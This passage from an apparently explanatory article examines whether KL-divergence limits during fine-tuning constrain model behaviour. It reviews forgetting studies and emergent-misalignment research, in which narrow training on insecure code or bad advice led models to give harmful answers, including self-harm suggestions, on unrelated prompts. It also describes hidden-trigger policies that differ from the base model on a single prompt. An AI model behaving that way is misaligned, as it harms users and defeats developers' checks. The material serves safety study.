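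In another of their comparisons, a small average did hide a large divergence. This comparison used BF16 with a less accurate way of computing attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of the text. The average KL was 0.067 nats and the average total variation distance was 0.07. On the worst question, the distance was 0.93, so the two programs' distributions for the first token barely overlapped. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the KL on that question was at least 2.0 nats, about 30 times the average.

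Wu and Xu recommend setting limits for separate groups of prompts. One of their rules allows the token probabilities to shift by more than a set amount on at most 15 percent of the prompts in any group. The ordinary BF16 version would have passed if all the questions were treated as one group, because it exceeded that amount on only 11.4 percent of them. But it would have failed on two smaller groups. It exceeded the amount on 33.9 percent of the 62 questions where the leading tokens were closest in probability, and on 16.3 percent of the 129 questions about subjects such as health, law and finance.

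Developers could apply the same kind of check to fine-tuning by reporting a separate KL for each type of prompt, such as medical questions or requests for code. This would reveal a large change in a small group of prompts, but only if they had defined that group.

### When the mix of prompts changes

A released model may receive the same prompts as in training but in different proportions. If no prompt is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, then

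average KL in use ≤ C × average KL in training

because each prompt's contribution to the average grows by a factor of at most C.

For example, suppose medical questions make up one in 1,000 training prompts and have a divergence of 100 nats each, while every other prompt has none. The average over the training prompts is 0.1 nats. If half of a hospital's prompts to the model are medical questions, the average there is 50 nats. Medical questions are 500 times as common as in training, and the average divergence is 500 times as large, which is the maximum the inequality allows.

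For a prompt that never occurred in training, no finite C is large enough, and the inequality gives no limit.

### Two policies that agree on every training prompt

No other theorem based only on the training average can give a limit either. To prove this, take any prompt z outside the training set and any response w to it, and compare two policies:

- Policy A copies the base model on every prompt.
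- Policy B copies the base model on every prompt except z, to which it always responds with w.

Both policies have an average KL of zero on the training prompts. On z, policy A's divergence is still zero, but policy B's is −ln π₀(w|z), where π₀(w|z) is the base model's probability of giving w. This can be very large: about 1,340 nats if w is as improbable as the string Kwa and colleagues found for their reward model.

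Both policies have the same training average, so any limit calculated from it must be the same for both. To hold for policy B whatever w is, that limit would have to allow any divergence. So even a training average of zero places no limit on behavior on z.

Stricter measures, such as a cap on density ratios or a limit on the worst training prompt, can't distinguish policies A and B, because the two have identical distributions on every training prompt. This problem is more basic than the one Cohen and colleagues raised about predictors in new situations, because policy B can be arbitrarily far from the base model even if the base model is perfect.

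Researchers have deliberately trained models that behave normally unless the prompt contains a particular trigger, so neural networks can represent policies much like B.

New prompts are easier to assess if they come from the same source as the training prompts, because developers can keep some prompts out of training and measure the divergence on those. If 3,000 randomly chosen held-out prompts all have a divergence below 1 nat, the developers can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.1 percent of prompts from that source reach 1 nat. The training average alone doesn't justify this conclusion, and the conclusion doesn't extend to prompts from other sources, such as prompts in another language or much longer documents.

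### Why drift might be correlated anyway

Policy B would be an odd result of ordinary training. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a training step on a mathematics question also changes the weights that produce medical answers. If training has barely changed the model's outputs on the training prompts, it may have barely changed them elsewhere too, but that is an empirical question.

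Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found evidence for it. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. They trained some models with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and others with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming, and counted any fall in performance as forgetting.

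The KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot of the old ones. For the language models, a quadratic function of this divergence accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). The paper's higher figure, 0.96, comes from a toy experiment. A small three-layer network learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, while the researchers tracked how well it could still recognize pictures of clothing.

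These figures use KL(base‖fine-tuned), the reverse of the usual penalty. In the toy experiment, KL(fine-tuned‖base) did almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. Total variation distance had an R² of 0.80, and measures of weight change had at most 0.58.

Other results from the toy experiment suggest the link is more than a coincidence. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL, then trained a network on them with supervised fine-tuning. It forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. (Their formula puts the base model first, which would make the divergence infinite for any perfectly accurate network. The opposite order gives a sensible answer.) They also found that training steps with a larger KL change on digits tended to move the weights in a direction that increased errors on clothing.

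A more direct test on unrelated text compared how the language models internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. Models trained by reinforcement learning had a similarity of 0.94 to the base model, where 1 is the maximum, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning had a similarity of 0.56. Both kinds of model had reached similar accuracy on the new task.

The training methods differ for a fairly simple reason. If answers are either right or wrong, the perfectly accurate policy closest to the base model keeps the base model's correct answers in their original proportions and drops the rest. If the base model is right 40 percent of the time, this policy diverges from it by only 0.92 nats, compared with 13.8 nats for a policy that always gives one correct answer to which the base model assigned a probability of one in a million.

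Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest accurate policy under idealized conditions that neural networks don't fully meet. They don't know why a larger KL on the new task disrupts old skills, or whether it also does so in the largest models.

### A less regular relation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. But they found a weaker relation between KL and forgetting.

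They estimated KL in the same order as Shenfeld and colleagues, using 100 examples of the new task. The correlation between this estimate and the average loss on other tasks was 0.52, which gives an R² of 0.27 for a straight-line fit. This isn't exactly comparable with 0.71, which came from a curve.

The table shows some of the results. "Own answers" means supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model, and "larger model's answers" means supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

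| Model and new task | Training | KL on the new task | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | Own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | Larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 points |
| Llama 1B, instruction following | Own answers | 52.4 | 6.9 points |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | Reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 points |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | Larger model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 points |

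One model with a KL divergence of 3.0 lost 14 points on other tasks, while another with a divergence of 70.6 lost none. A developer therefore can't expect a given KL value to indicate the same amount of forgetting for every model and task.

Chen and colleagues list 18 runs with these measurements. In the six reinforcement learning runs, the divergence was much lower than in supervised runs on the same model and task, and the models lost at most 1.6 points. Among the 12 supervised runs, the correlation is only about 0.37, so part of the overall figure reflects the difference between the two methods. But the correlation across all 18 runs rises to about 0.62 with the logarithm of the KL, which is reasonable to use for values that range from 0.4 to 1,255.

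Repeated training on a fixed sample of the original model's correct answers caused severe forgetting. This is surprising because those answers follow exactly the distribution of the accurate policy closest to the original model, so training on them should be about as gentle as possible. When Chen and colleagues drew fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, Qwen models reached similar accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting.

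They also compared reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty. Removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. A small KL divergence can therefore coincide with little forgetting even when the KL penalty isn't the cause.

Neither paper tests whether a small KL prevents rare misconduct on new prompts. Both measure average performance, mostly on tests of skill. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets but averaged those results with results from other tasks, such as mathematics. The rate of dangerous outputs could rise from one in a million responses to one in 10,000 without visibly changing such an average.

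Both papers also computed the KL in the order that is sensitive to lost behavior, while the usual penalty uses the opposite order, which is more sensitive to new behavior. Their evidence that KL predicts lost skills therefore isn't direct evidence that the usual penalty predicts new misconduct.

### When a narrow change spreads

Because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, training can also cause unwanted changes in its answers to unrelated prompts. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned a model to answer programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including suggestions of self-harm. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

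Kaczér and colleagues reproduced it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained separate models on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, using 5,400 examples for each. They then asked eight unrelated open-ended questions, each in three formats, and used another language model to judge the answers. The original model gave misaligned answers 0.08 percent of the time, compared with 19.75 percent after training on bad medical advice and 26.25 percent after training on bad security advice.

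These results support the claim that drift is correlated across prompts, but they aren't an example of a small KL on training prompts with a large change in behavior elsewhere. On new medical questions like those in training, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.23 percent to 51.73 percent. The event bound implies that the average KL was at least 2.4 nats on those questions and at least 0.9 nats on the unrelated ones. A developer who measured the KL on medical questions would have seen that the model had changed a lot, but not that the change had spread to unrelated questions.

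To study why narrow fine-tuning changes behavior on unrelated prompts, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared a model's internal activity before and after such fine-tuning. The changes on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts overlapped to a moderate or high degree, as one would expect if both came from the same change in the weights. They also tried different learning schedules to find a narrower solution, but none clearly produced better general behavior while fitting the training data equally well.

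One explanation, from Soligo and colleagues as summarized by Kaczér and colleagues, is that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one field only, and is more stable. If so, training may tend to produce general misalignment unless something discourages it.

However, the effect is sensitive to details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but this turned out to depend largely on differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly switch the same model between misaligned and aligned.

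### A penalty on which prompts?

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty could stop the spread. They computed the penalty, with a weight of 0.1, only on the narrow training examples. It therefore directly discouraged departures from the original model on medical questions, for example, but not on other topics.

They also tested a method that acts on other prompts. They took ordinary requests from a general dataset, had the original model answer them, and added these answers to the training data as an additional 5 percent. This is closely related to a KL penalty, because training on the original model's answers lowers KL(base‖fine-tuned) on the added prompts.

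In each cell of the table, the number before the slash is the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and the number after it is the rate on new questions from the same field as the training data.

| Training data | No protection | KL penalty on the narrow examples | Original model's answers to added prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% / 51.6% | 0.4% / 25.7% | 0.7% / 54.1% |
| Legal | 25.3% / 22.7% | 2.2% / 8.7% | 1.3% / 22.5% |
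| Medical | 19.8% / 51.7% | 1.6% / 35.8% | 4.9% / 52.2% |
| Security | 26.3% / 16.8% | 2.0% / 6.6% | 0.6% / 17.7% |

The KL penalty cut misaligned answers to unrelated questions by more than 90 percent in every case, so a penalty on one kind of prompt did affect behavior on others. But it also reduced the narrow behavior, which the model was supposed to learn, by about 30 to 60 percent. With the added prompts, the model learned the narrow behavior fully and still gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere, although the protection was weaker for medical advice.

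(Nobody wants a model that gives bad medical advice, of course. Kaczér and colleagues treat the narrow behavior as a stand-in for whatever a customer might legitimately want to teach a model.)

With the added prompts, the model had a low rate of misconduct, but its general behavior still changed considerably. Between 12 and 17 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were incoherent, compared with 1 percent for the original model and at most 2.3 percent with the KL penalty.

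The choice of added examples also mattered. The researchers' preferred method chose examples that an aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, and excluded refusals. In models trained on bad medical advice, this method reduced the misaligned rate on unrelated questions to 1.5 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for examples chosen at random from the same dataset.

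These results are from single runs, with a language model as the judge. The main results include the weight of the penalty but not the KL that the models reached. However, the reported rates imply that even with the penalty, the average KL was at least 1.5 nats on new medical questions and at least 0.03 on unrelated ones. The penalized model therefore didn't stay close to the original on medical questions, though it could have on unrelated ones.

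A KL penalty on the training prompts can also prevent useful learning. In one test, Kaczér and colleagues redefined arithmetic symbols, such as using a plus sign for another operation, and trained the model to simplify expressions under the new rules. Accuracy reached 30 to 38 percent with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed at 1 percent or below with the KL penalty. The penalty did not lower the score on questions in Faroese, which was 44.6 percent with it and 41.6 percent without.

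Penalizing change on other prompts leaves the model free to change where the developers want it to. But any list of added prompts is finite, so the argument from policies A and B still applies to every prompt that isn't on it. The developers are relying on the network to generalize from the added prompts to the rest.

The effect of a KL penalty may also not last through later training. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found that a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment spread after a small amount of further training without the penalty.
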